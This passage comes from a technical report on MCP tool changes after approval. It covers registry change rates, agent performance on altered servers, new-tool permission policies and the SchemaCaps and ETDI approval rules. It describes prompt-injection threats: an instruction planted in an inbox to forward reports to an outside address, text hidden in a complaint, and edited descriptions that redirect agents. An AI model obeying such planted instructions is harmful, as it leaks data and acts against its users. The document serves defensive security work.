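Changes on npm were mainly to whole tools and their descriptions, while changes on Smithery were mainly to arguments. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted servers try not to disrupt services people already use. Four of the six patterns change what an agent can call or what it can put into a call, which matters for permissions. The other two change only text, but text can also redirect an agent.

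Of the tools in each server's first version, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were gone. The average number of tools and arguments also rose over time. The version histories differ in length, so an administrator can't use these figures to predict how many tools will change in a month. The selection of servers may also affect the figures, because Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 packages with their histories but could run only about a third.

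Tools can also become unavailable when the whole server stops working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Most failures were rejected requests or internal server errors, which the researchers attribute to incompatible updates.

### How agents perform as tools change

To measure how tool changes affect agents, Liu and colleagues took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 tasks that each needed several tools. A Claude model then edited the servers' source code, making one kind of change per round while keeping the original functions working, and a second model tested each altered tool. Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. A judging model scored how well each agent completed its task, from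 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower after five rounds than at the start. GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7% and Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4%, but Opus 4.6's fell only about 5%. The three models whose scores didn't fall had started with low or middling ones.

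Liu and colleagues found that, for the three strongest models, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and wrong choices of tool hardly increased. The agents could still use the tools, but changes disrupted the order of their work, and the agents made redundant calls as they tried to recover.

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, it searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. In the altered version, one argument's description had a new sentence saying that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up one code for each city, searched only between those two stations, and missed the other trains, so its score fell to 5. The server still accepted city names, so the new sentence was enough to change which calls the agent made.

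Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, the largest drop for any kind of change. Editing a tool's description lowered it by 0.81 and removing a tool by 0.13. These estimates are rough because the study divided the effect equally among the kinds of change when a server had several. The small drop for removal is also less reassuring because the editing model moved the removed tool's essential functions into another tool. If the tracker's provider withdrew `create_issue` without replacing it, the support assistant would have no other way to file a bug.

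The overall decline may partly reflect how the study chose its tasks. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent had completed on the original servers, which put any other version at a disadvantage. They also ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current ones. This confirms that a different version of a server can reduce an agent's performance, but it doesn't show that updates make servers harder to use, because the agent did worse on the older versions.

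The company therefore has a practical reason to watch for changes, as well as a security one. If the support assistant suddenly needs twice as many calls to find an issue, an edited description may be the cause. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by giving the agent a memory of earlier work, which raised GPT-5.4's score on the most altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71. All the models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may cope better.

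### The registry census

Providers can list their servers in MCP's public registry, with a name, a short description, and the packages or web addresses that clients use to reach them. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared each of their versions with the next, making 37,160 comparisons.

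The comparison covered the description, the packages and the remote addresses. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of these:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description changed | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

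Kraishan counts a change as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the servers changed silently. Every rewritten description counts, even if the provider only corrected a typo, so the figure does not imply that providers concealed anything.

The 4.2% that moved to a different host are more important for security. These 370 servers kept their registry names, but a client that looks up the address under the same name will now send its requests to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, such as a provider changing hosting companies. But neither the registry nor the client can distinguish such a move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify clients of the move if they have already installed the server. Kraishan recommends that clients store the approved host and tell the user if it changes,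 and that the registry treat a new host as a reason to ask for consent again.

These percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21.0% of servers changed their advertised information and 1.7% moved to another host.

Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared in the registry. Publishers may often correct a new entry soon after seeing it. Kraishan concludes that a review made at installation typically describes a server that has already changed, but this applies only to the servers that changed.

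Kraishan also scanned source code for signs of security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the weaknesses to careless development. The association doesn't mean that changing a description makes a server unsafe. Only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real problems.

The census can miss changes to tools because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A provider can add `bulk_update_issues`, rename `delete_issue` or rewrite every input schema without changing anything that Kraishan measured. The share of servers with changing tools could therefore be higher than 51.1%.

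### Eighty-nine days of changes

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry over time. An automated job checked it every four hours and saved a copy if something had changed, which produced 120 copies between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Bharti then compared two digests for each server across the copies, one of its whole record and one of its description.

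On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. It is tempting to calculate the share that will have changed after a month like this:

```
1 - (1 - 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%
```

The measured share was only 11.9%. The formula assumes that each change affects a random server, but some servers change repeatedly. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed often enough never changed in the 89 days, while the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes. Descriptions changed less often than other fields, and 3.3% of them were different after 30 days.

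These rates are much lower than Kraishan's 51.1%, mainly because Bharti counted all servers present at the start of a period, including those that never published a second version, and followed them for at most three months. Kraishan counted only servers with several versions, over as much as 11 months.

New servers changed the most. Servers that Bharti could follow for at least ten weeks had 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth. A company that connects a server soon after its launch can therefore expect more changes than average.

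Among the 861 servers whose descriptions state how many tools they have, the stated number rose 248 times and fell 17 times. One server's count went from eight to 27 in a day. The numbers come from promotional text, and nobody compared them with the actual tool lists. Still, they are consistent with the growth that Liu and colleagues measured in the code, and both suggest that providers add tools far more often than they remove them.

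Bharti also counted 778 cases in which a server's name disappeared from the registry and later returned. The registry record had changed in 43 of them, and the description had changed in 12. Technical faults probably caused most of the disappearances. The data don't show whether the same publisher controlled a name before and after it disappeared, but a publisher must control the matching GitHub account or web domain to use a name. A permission tied only to the registry name would apply to the returned server without anyone checking the new record.

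### Why past changes are a poor guide

Someone who reviews thousands of servers can't reread every description each week. One shortcut is to recheck the servers that changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, selecting the top 5%, and counting how many of the later changes occurred on those servers.

| Servers that later changed | Share caught by rechecking the top 5% |
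|---|---|
| Known servers with any change | 26% to 29% |
| Known servers with a new description | 19% to 22% |
| All servers with a new description, including later arrivals | About 9% to 12% |

Past changes did help to predict new ones. In a separate comparison of the two halves of the study, descriptions changed in the second half for 13.8% of servers whose descriptions had changed in the first, and for 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their descriptions, about as many as the 609 that make up the top 5%. Checking more servers would have meant choosing among thousands with no recorded changes. About half of the servers that later changed their descriptions weren't in the registry yet when Bharti made the ranking, so they had no history to base a prediction on.

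Bharti recommends storing a digest of each description and reviewing the description whenever its digest changes. At the registry's size in July, this would have required about 39 reviews a day. Periodic checks of every server would cover the rest. Checking each server weekly would mean about 2,700 checks a day.

Like the census, the study can miss tool changes, because a server's tools can change every day while its registry record stays the same. Liu and colleagues examined the tools themselves, but by version rather than by date. So none of the three studies gives the monthly rate at which tool definitions change on running servers, which the company would need to plan its reviews.

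The company can avoid the ranking problem, though, because it has a handful of servers, not 19,000. Each time a client or gateway fetches the tracker's list, a program can compare every definition with the version the company last reviewed. The program should check Support's and Engineering's lists separately if their credentials produce different ones.

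## Tools that are added, renamed or removed after permissions are set

The tracker's provider can change its tool list at any time, but the company's nine records stay as an administrator wrote them. After each update, the permission system needs an answer for every tool on the new list, including tools that nobody at the company has seen. The new-tool policy supplies that answer. It works as a function that takes a tool without a record and returns a state, such as on, off or "needs approval":

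```
state(tool) = value in the tool's record    if a record exists
              new_tool_policy(tool)         if none does
```

Every permission system contains such a function, even if no settings page mentions it. A plain allowlist always returns "off" for an unseen tool, and a plain denylist always returns "on". Products that let administrators choose usually offer two or three of these policies:

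| Policy | State of a new tool | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Enable all | On | Nothing |
| Enable only read tools | On if it has a read label, otherwise off | Whether the tool only reads |
| Disable until reviewed | Off | Nothing |

Only the policy for read tools looks at the tool itself, so it is the only one that a wrong label can defeat.

### What products do with a new tool

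ChatGPT has all three. According to OpenAI's description of 2 December 2026, an administrator can choose "Enable all new actions", "Only enable new read actions" or "Disable new actions" for apps that support the setting. The last option applies only to actions that the provider introduces after it is selected. Suppose the tracker's app is set to "Enable all new actions" and a tool called `bulk_delete` arrives on Monday. If an administrator selects "Disable new actions" on Tuesday, `bulk_delete` stays on until the administrator also switches it off in the list of actions.

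TrueFoundry's gateway has a similar switch, "Enable new tools by default", which seems to work differently. When it is off, agents can use only the tools that an administrator has explicitly enabled. By that description, turning it off on Tuesday would immediately hide `bulk_delete`, but it could also hide older tools that agents used every day and nobody had explicitly enabled. After changing a new-tool policy, an administrator should therefore also check the existing tools, looking for unwanted ones that are still available in ChatGPT and needed ones that are no longer available in TrueFoundry.

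ChatGPT is stricter with custom apps, which companies connect themselves. When an administrator approves one, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* (October 2026). The provider's later changes have no effect on the workspace until an administrator selects "Refresh" and publishes the update. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new actions are then deselected by default.

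Cassidy, which makes AI agents for businesses, offers the same three choices as ChatGPT. It sorts the actions of custom connectors into "Read", "Write" and "Other". Its policy for read actions turns on only those actions, so an action with no clear category stays off until someone reviews it.

Approval settings allow a fourth policy, in which the new tool is on but a person has to approve each call. Anthropic uses this policy for managed agents, which run on its servers. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that all of an MCP server's tools start enabled but set to `always_ask`, so that new tools don't run without approval. For developers who want new tools to stay off until they are reviewed, Anthropic's *MCP connector* suggests setting the default to disabled.

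Asking works well if somebody is there to answer. A managed agent's session waits indefinitely for a reply, so a nightly job that tries to use a new tool may still be waiting in the morning. Asking also leaves the review to whoever is using the agent. Ana can judge whether to delete one issue, but she may not know that `bulk_delete` is new or that the company has a rule about deletion.

### Claude's undocumented case

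In Claude's role editor, an administrator can give the "All connectors" row one permission level or set it to "Custom". With one level, any connector the organisation adds later gets that level. With "Custom", a new connector is blocked until an administrator sets it, according to Anthropic (7 November 2026). Anthropic does not document what happens to a new tool on a connector that an administrator has set tool by tool.

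Suppose Support's role has the tracker itself set to "Custom", with a value for each tool, when `bulk_delete` appears. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's guides to custom roles and connectors don't state which value the new tool gets. "Blocked" would match the rule for new connectors, but that is only a guess. Anthropic also explains that an owner can set the organisation's own policy for a category of tools or for single tools, but the guide doesn't mention tools added later.

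Even if "Custom" blocks new tools, Ana might still get `bulk_delete`. Claude uses the most permissive value from her roles, so if Engineering's role sets the whole tracker to "Always allow", Support's block has no effect for her. Only the organisation's policy could then block the tool, and the value that policy gives a new tool is also undocumented.

The company could test this by connecting its own small server with two harmless tools, setting each tool's permission individually in a role, and then adding a third tool. A member with that role can then refresh the connector and ask Claude to use the third tool. An administrator should repeat the test from time to time, because undocumented behaviour can change without notice.

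According to Anthropic, a developer with a connector listed in its directory can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without submitting the connector again. The developer has to edit the tool names on the public listing separately, and a reviewer has to approve the edit, so the listing can lag behind the server. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* added that Anthropic had no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected.

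New tools don't always appear in Claude automatically. Wheelhouse, which makes pricing software for rental hosts, can usually refresh its users' tool lists remotely. When it can't, Wheelhouse's *Refreshing your Claude connector to get new tools* tells users to select "Refresh tools list" themselves. A provider may therefore have already released a tool such as `bulk_delete` even if an administrator doesn't see it in the settings.

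### Grants to tools that don't exist yet

A grant to `search_issues` covers one tool. A grant to a category, a name pattern or a whole connector covers every tool that fits the description when the agent makes its call. Whoever controls what fits can extend the grant without touching the company's settings:

| What the company allows | Who can extend it later |
|---|---|
| All of the tracker's read tools | The provider, by labelling another tool as read-only |
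| Tools whose names start with `search_` | The provider, by choosing such a name |
| Every tool on the tracker | The provider, by adding any tool |
| Every tool on every connector | The organisation, by adding a connector, and then that connector's provider |

An organisation can have grants of this kind without having chosen them. When Anthropic enables connector permissions for an organisation, every existing custom role receives "Always allow" for all connectors. This preserves members' existing access, but unless the organisation edits those roles, it also allows connectors added later, up to the limit set by the organisation's policy.

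A button that changes many items at once may also affect items added later. PostHog, which makes analytics software, built a screen where a team can enable or disable all its servers, and the switch also sets the state of servers added to the catalog later (cvolzer3, 2026, *feat(mcp-gateway): team MCP gateway UI replacing the marketplace behind the mcp-gateway flag*). TrueFoundry's "Select all" button, by contrast, ticks the tools that exist now. If "Enable new tools by default" is off, tools added later stay hidden.

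The same distinction applies to Claude's own features. Roles set to "All capabilities" gain new features as Anthropic launches them, while roles set to "Only selected" include only the features an administrator picked, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* (3 December 2026). But Anthropic makes an exception for some features that get their own switch. For example, roles that already granted Claude Code have its cloud sessions and remote control turned on, so that nobody's access changes.

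A company can reasonably carry permissions over in this way when it knows the history of its own features. An MCP client can't do the same for `remove_issue`, because the definition doesn't show that the tool used to be called `delete_issue`.

Android had a similar problem with its permission groups. From Android 6.0 (2015), apps asked for sensitive permissions while running, and the system sorted them into groups such as contacts. If a user had let an app read contacts and an update later requested permission to change them, Android granted the request without a new prompt. In 2017, Android 8.0 stopped giving apps built for that version permissions in a group that they hadn't yet requested. But once the user had granted one permission in a group, later requests for others in that group could still succeed without a prompt. Google has since advised developers to request each permission they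 need and not to rely on the groups, which can change between versions.

An Android user who let an app read contacts hadn't necessarily agreed to let it change them. Similarly, a company that approves today's read tools hasn't examined those added next month. But Google decided which group an Android system permission belonged to, so an app's developer couldn't move the permission for changing contacts into a more harmless group. MCP tools usually lack this safeguard because their providers label them.

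### Who decides that a tool only reads

Enabling only new read tools is a compromise that depends on the tools being labelled correctly. In MCP the label is `readOnlyHint`, which the provider sets. Under the 2025 versions of the MCP specification, clients were already supposed to treat such labels as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server.

If the tracker's provider marks `bulk_delete` as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, the policy switches it on. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" and Cassidy's "Ask before changes" settings both let an app read without asking. If a product uses the same classification to switch tools on and to decide when to ask for approval, the wrong label also lets `bulk_delete` run without approval.

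Providers can also leave the label out. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Claude Cowork then treats the tool as one that can write. This is safe, though inconvenient for harmless searches.

Netlify, which hosts websites, advises administrators in *Claude admin configuration* to set its read-only tools to "Always allow", its write and delete tools to "Ask", and its "Other tools" to "Always allow". Netlify presumably knows which tools are in "Other tools" today. But Anthropic doesn't document whether Claude also applies the setting to tools added later. If it does, a new tool in that category could change a website without asking for approval.

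Guessing a tool's default permission from its name is no better. In PostHog code under review on 30 July 2026, the screen for sharing a server with an agent initially set tools to "do not use" if their names matched a pattern for destructive tools, and to approved otherwise. One automated reviewer pointed out that a sensitive tool might not match the pattern. Another pointed out that a malicious server could name a destructive tool `search`, and proposed blocking every tool until the user allowed it.

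An administrator can correct a tool's label in TrueFoundry's gateway by marking the tool as read-only or destructive. But somebody has to look at the tool first, and if the policy enables new read tools, agents may already be using it by then.

Even a correct label isn't always enough, because a read-only tool such as `export_project` can still copy data out. If the provider adds `export_all_projects` and accurately marks it as read-only, the policy switches it on, even though the company has blocked `export_project`. The read-only policy therefore suits servers where every read is harmless and the company trusts the provider's labels. It doesn't suit the tracker, where some reads could do harm.

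Anthropic's managed agents can avoid relying on a tool's label by using the `auto` policy, under which Anthropic's server evaluates each call rather than each tool. The server considers the tool, the arguments, the agent's earlier calls and the user's request. It then runs the call, denies it or pauses for approval, and the developer's program can't override a denial. The server could therefore deny a call to a new `bulk_delete` tool even if the tool's label were wrong.

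Text from a tool result doesn't count as the user's intent under `auto`, so an instruction hidden in a complaint that the agent reads through `read_issue` shouldn't help an attacker. But if the company passed customers' messages to the agent as user messages, the server would treat them as intent, and a customer's message could lead it to allow a call. Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for tools that such users shouldn't run without a review. The documentation gives no error rates for `auto`, so there is no basis for using it in place of a block.

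### One update under an allowlist and a denylist

To see how the policies differ in practice, take the tracker's original six tools and suppose that the company has one list for all its agents. It could write the plan either way:

```
allowlist: search_issues, read_issue, create_issue, update_issue
denylist:  delete_issue, export_project
```

Both lists identify tools by server and name, and at first they permit the same four tools. On 1 March, the provider adds `bulk_delete`, renames `delete_issue` to `remove_issue` and removes `export_project`. On 1 April, `export_project` returns. The administrator makes no changes during this period.

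| Tool | Before the update | Under the allowlist | Under the denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues`, `read_issue`, `create_issue`, `update_issue` | On | On | On |
| `bulk_delete` | Didn't exist | Off | On, without a review |
| `remove_issue` | Off, as `delete_issue` | Off | On: the block is lost |
| `export_project` in March | Off | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| `export_project` from April | Off | Off | Off, if its entry is still on the list |

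Under the denylist, agents that couldn't delete anything in February have two ways to do so in March. The settings still show a block on `delete_issue`, and an administrator who tests it by calling that name still gets an error, but the error now comes from the server, which no longer has that tool. A useful test has to try every tool on the current list that can delete.

The block on `export_project` lasts only if its entry stays in the list while the tool is gone. In March the entry matches no tool, so an administrator might remove it as outdated, or a script might rebuild the list from only the tools that exist. If either happens, `export_project` is on for every agent when it returns in April. Preventing this requires keeping the block after the tool is removed, which a later section describes.

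A grant can take effect again in the same way. Suppose the company had reviewed `export_project` in February and added it to the allowlist. While the tool is missing in March, the entry has no effect, and software such as Anthropic's API returns no error for it. When the tool returns in April, agents can call it immediately under the old approval, even if the provider has rewritten it to include attachments or private comments and nobody has reviewed the new version. Under the denylist, the approved tool would have no entry, so agents could call it again too.

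A stored digest would detect a removed tool's return if its definition had changed, but not if the provider had changed only the code behind it. It is hard to estimate how often tools return like this, because Bharti's count of names that left the registry and came back covers whole servers, not individual tools.

If a system enables only new read tools, the same update leaves `bulk_delete` and `remove_issue` off, as long as the provider labels them correctly. `export_project` also stays off if the system kept its old block. If the system discarded the block when the tool disappeared, it treats the tool as new in April and enables it, because the tool is correctly labeled as read. ChatGPT's policy covers actions "introduced later", which leaves unclear whether a returning action counts as new.

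The allowlist permits no more than the denylist in any row of the table, but it can block a permitted tool when the provider renames it. If the provider had renamed `update_issue` to `edit_issue`, the coding agent would have lost the tool under the allowlist but kept it under the denylist.

### What it costs to disable new tools

The engineering team would notice such a loss first, because the coding agent could no longer mark a bug as fixed. The replacement tool would be switched off in the settings. With a custom app in ChatGPT, the company might take some time to find the cause. Calls can fail when the live server no longer matches the stored snapshot, but the error doesn't prompt the user to ask for an update, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that the app needs a review. To fix the problem, an administrator needs permission to manage the app and a working connection to it.

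Replacing an app can create work for administrators. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app and stopped listing the three separate apps. The unified actions were on by default in Business workspaces but off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enabled them. An administrator on the Google side might then have to authorise updated scopes before members could use the actions or new members could connect.

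Under the cautious default, members of an Enterprise workspace couldn't use the new actions until at least one administrator had acted, but the company could first decide whether ChatGPT should edit spreadsheets through the Drive app at all. A Business workspace that didn't want the actions had to switch them off afterwards.

Reviews also take work. New tools were among the six most common changes that Liu and colleagues found in MCP servers, so a company with many servers can expect a steady queue of tools to review. Runbear, which makes agents for workplace chat, has a page for such a queue, but it covers only tools that staff connect to an agent, not those that a provider adds. According to Runbear's *Tool approvals*, a newly connected tool is "pending" and the agent can't call it until an administrator approves it. If the administrator denies it, the tool stays visible but unusable, so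 the person who connected it can see the decision.

A separate "pending" state is worth copying. With only "on" and "off", a tool nobody has reviewed looks the same as one the company has rejected, and an administrator reviewing the queue could enable both. Runbear also lets administrators approve requests in bulk, which is convenient. But an administrator who approves 40 tools at once has hardly reviewed them, and the result may be no better than enabling everything.

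Somebody soon complains when a tool is wrongly disabled, but nobody may notice that `bulk_delete` is wrongly enabled until an agent deletes a project's issues. Disabling new tools by default is therefore better for a server that holds customer data and can destroy records. Enabling them by default is easier to defend for a server that the company writes itself, provided that its developers review each tool before release.

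The program that compares the tracker's current list with the last reviewed one can shorten the delay by alerting an administrator to new names the same day. If one name disappears as another appears, the administrator should treat the change as a possible rename. Any block should be copied to the new name immediately, but a grant should be copied only after someone has read the new definition. After the update of 1 March, either `remove_issue` or `bulk_delete` could be the new name for `delete_issue`, so the company would want to copy the block to both.

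## When an approved tool's definition changes

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which could be any string. Every call that worked before the update still worked afterwards, but the agent could now choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Any existing rule about permitted commands had been written for one shell, so it no longer determined what could run.

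*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses this release to show a gap in how clients handle approvals. A new or renamed tool has a name that no permission record contains. But this release kept the same server and tool name, so an existing "always allow" would have carried over to a more powerful tool without anyone deciding that it should.

### Compatible updates can widen a tool

An update is compatible if the new version accepts every call that the old version accepted. It widens the tool if agents can now call it with values or effects that the approved version didn't allow. Compatibility matters to developers, whose programs would otherwise break, while widening matters to whoever approved the tool. Suppose the tracker's `create_issue` rejects arguments that its schema doesn't declare:

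| Change to `create_issue` | Do old calls still work? | Does it widen the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| An optional `visibility` argument appears | Yes | Yes |
| A required `visibility` argument appears | No | Yes |
| `project`, once limited to a fixed list, accepts any string | Yes | Yes |
| `body` becomes required | Not those without a body | No |
| The provider corrects a typo in the description | Yes | No |

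Some widenings are easy to miss. If the provider changes an argument's default value, a call that leaves out the argument has a different effect even though its text is the same. Ameur and colleagues also count it as widening when a schema stops rejecting undeclared arguments, because an administrator can't write a rule for an argument that has no name yet.

Only some new arguments are dangerous. Ameur and colleagues call an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, for whom it acts or how it runs. `shell` is authority-bearing, and so is a web address to which a tool sends its results, but a limit on the number of search results is not.

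### Four rules for asking again

When a client fetches a changed definition, it needs a rule for whether the old approval still applies. The simplest rule is to accept every change. The client replaces the old definition, finds that the tool's name still matches the permission record, and continues under the old approval.

Pinning is the strictest of the four:

1. When someone approves a tool, the client stores the definition and a digest of it.
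2. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it computes the digest again.
3. If the two digests match, the approval stands.
4. If they differ, the client suspends the tool and asks for a new approval.
5. An approval replaces the stored definition and digest.

The client should keep the whole definition as well as the digest, because a digest can show that something changed but not what. A company can pin the entire definition, or pin only the input schema to avoid reviewing every reworded description.

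Under a compatibility rule, the client checks whether the new schema still accepts every old call, and asks for approval again only if it doesn't. This protects programs from breaking, but it would have allowed the change to `shell` without asking.

SchemaCaps, the rule Ameur and colleagues propose, has the client ask for approval again when any argument visible in the schema can take a value it couldn't take before. They compared the four rules on a small server with one tool for sending reports and another for deploying software. An inbox on the server contained a planted instruction to forward reports to an outside address. Instead of a model, they used a script that always obeyed the instruction.

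| Change after approval | Accept everything | Pin | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports can go to an extra recipient | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked |
| One update permits undeclared arguments, a later one makes use of that | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked |
| The deployment tool accepts another environment | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Blocked |
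| A harmless `priority` argument appears | No question | Asks | No question | Asks |
| The server's code changes but the schema doesn't | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

Pinning and SchemaCaps did equally well here, and both produced an unnecessary question about `priority`. Any advantage of SchemaCaps over pinning therefore depends on how many other questions it avoids. Comparing definitions can't detect the change in the last row, as *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) also points out. The next section covers such changes.

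### How SchemaCaps compares two schemas

Let S be the approved input schema and S′ the new one, and let [S] be the set of all calls that S accepts. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The two properties are then:

```
compatible:        [S] ⊆ [S′]
does not widen:    π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

K is the set of arguments to compare. By default, it includes every declared argument and one catch-all for any undeclared arguments the schema may allow. π_K reduces each call to the effective values of the arguments in K. An argument's effective value is its value in the call or, if the call omits it, the schema's default. If there is neither, the effective value is a marker meaning that the server sets the value.

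Compatibility requires the old calls to be valid under the new schema, whereas SchemaCaps requires the new values to be among the old ones. For example, a provider might add an optional `visibility` argument that can be `public` or `private`. Under the approved schema, the only effective value was "the server decides". The new schema also allows `public` and `private`, which aren't in the old set, so the client asks the user.

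A schema can also restrict how arguments are combined. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a schema that requires either `id` or `full_path` in one version and neither in the next. Before the update, a call could omit either argument but not both. A program that checked one argument at a time would miss this change.

The client works through these steps when a definition changes:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend all its tools.
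2. If someone has newly marked an approved argument as harmless in the client's own list of labels, suspend the tool.
3. If the tool's hints have become more worrying, for instance because it is no longer marked as read-only, suspend it.
4. If the input schema is the same as before, keep the approval.
5. If the approved schema makes some arguments depend on others, or the client can't resolve part of it, suspend the tool, because a check of single arguments could be wrong.
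6. Check each argument that nobody has marked as harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new, has become optional, accepts an empty value for the first time, has a different default, or can take any value outside its old range.
7. If nothing has triggered a suspension, attach the approval to the new schema and write a signed entry in a log.

The person who answers the approval request can approve the new version, approve it with a stricter rule on its arguments, or refuse it. If the provider later undoes the change that widened the tool's definition, the client lifts the suspension without asking again.

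If an update only narrows a tool, the client doesn't prompt for approval again, even if the update breaks old calls. The approval then covers only the narrower version, so if the provider removed a value from a list in May and restored it in June, the client would prompt for approval in June.

SchemaCaps can miss a new argument because step 6 triggers a question only if the approved schema rejected undeclared arguments. JSON Schema accepts them by default, and the tracker's definition of `create_issue` doesn't forbid them. Formally, the company's approval already covered calls with a `visibility` field, even if the server ignored it, so the client would accept the new argument silently, whereas pinning would catch it. A company that uses SchemaCaps should therefore treat a schema that allows undeclared arguments as very broad when it first approves the tool.

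SchemaCaps also ignores descriptions, so step 4 would have let through the new sentence that misled the agent in Liu and colleagues' train search. It does not compare output schemas, which define the results a tool returns.

### What Ameur and colleagues proved and what they tested

Ameur and colleagues checked part of their reasoning with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved that a series of updates can't widen a tool if no single update does, so a provider can't get around the rule by splitting a large change into small ones. They also proved when it is enough to check a tool's arguments one at a time. Both proofs assume that the client compares the schemas correctly at each step.

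Only test results support the accuracy of the comparison. No program can decide for every pair of JSON schemas whether one accepts only values that the other also accepts. Ameur and colleagues used an existing checker, jsonsubschema, which wrongly answered "yes" on 4 of their 17 trial questions. They rewrote the inputs that caused the errors, then had a second program search at random for a counterexample to each "yes". On 314 generated pairs where the right answer was "no", the original checker was wrong 37 times and the improved one made no errors.

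They also generated 600 small schema changes whose exact answer they could work out, and 330 of these widened something. The version of SchemaCaps submitted for review silently accepted 27 of the 330, mostly cases where the provider had removed an argument that was required or had a default, leaving the server to set its value. After they added two checks, the rule missed none of the 330 and none of 333 in a second set, but it asked about 123 of the 270 changes that widened nothing. The compatibility rule missed 272 of the 330.

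Real servers provide no exact answer to compare with, so Ameur and colleagues took the 553 schema changes that SchemaCaps had accepted silently and generated 55,003 calls from the new schemas. The old schemas accepted every call. These results make a serious error in the comparison unlikely, although the earlier 27 misses show that a rule that looks sound can still miss cases. The test generator also favoured small schemas, which are easier to compare than some real ones.

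The rule usually adds little delay. A prototype that sits between client and server added about half a millisecond to each call. Deciding about a changed tool typically took 22 milliseconds, but the slowest decision took 10.5 seconds, and calls had to wait for it.

### Signed versions

A client that pins a definition can detect a change but can't tell who made it. It also has no way to know whether the first definition it received was genuine. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that addresses both problems. The provider gives each definition a version number and a list of the permissions it needs, and signs the whole with a private key. The client then checks it as follows:

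1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. If the version number is one that the user approved, it compares the digest with the stored one. A difference suggests tampering, so the client asks again.
3. If the version is newer, it asks for a new approval.
4. If the version is older than the approved one, the client's policy decides whether to allow it, warn or block.

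An attacker who copied the tracker's name, descriptions and schemas to another server couldn't produce the tracker's signature. The version check can also detect a server's return to an old release, perhaps one with a known flaw.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that a tool's definition include a digest of the contract for the service behind it, such as a machine-readable description of the tracker's own programming interface. If the provider changed that interface, the digest would change, and the client would ask for approval again even if the tool's description and schema stayed the same. This works only as far as the provider keeps the contract accurate, because the client can't inspect the service itself.

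A valid signature shows who published an update but not that the update is acceptable. Desktop Commander's developers could have signed version 0.1.35 just as they signed 0.1.34. The client asks about every new version, so users answer no fewer questions with signing than with pinning. Nobody benefits until providers manage keys and sign each release, and clients verify signatures and store approvals. Bhatt and colleagues published working code but didn't measure how users respond to the questions.

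MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool is still the one somebody approved. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, recommends signed definitions, stored digests, a new approval for each version and a permanent log of changes. A formal proposal, SEP-1766, would have servers publish a digest for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). Clients can already compute a digest themselves from the definition they receive. Kraishan also suggests that the public registry could keep each version of a server's tool definitions and publish the differences in a form that clients can read.

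### How many questions each rule produces

To measure the burden of the rules, Ameur and colleagues installed old releases of MCP servers and requested the tool list from each release. They chose the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded servers from other developers, all of which run on the user's machine. The 604 releases that returned a list came from 39 servers and dated from January 2025 to September 2026.

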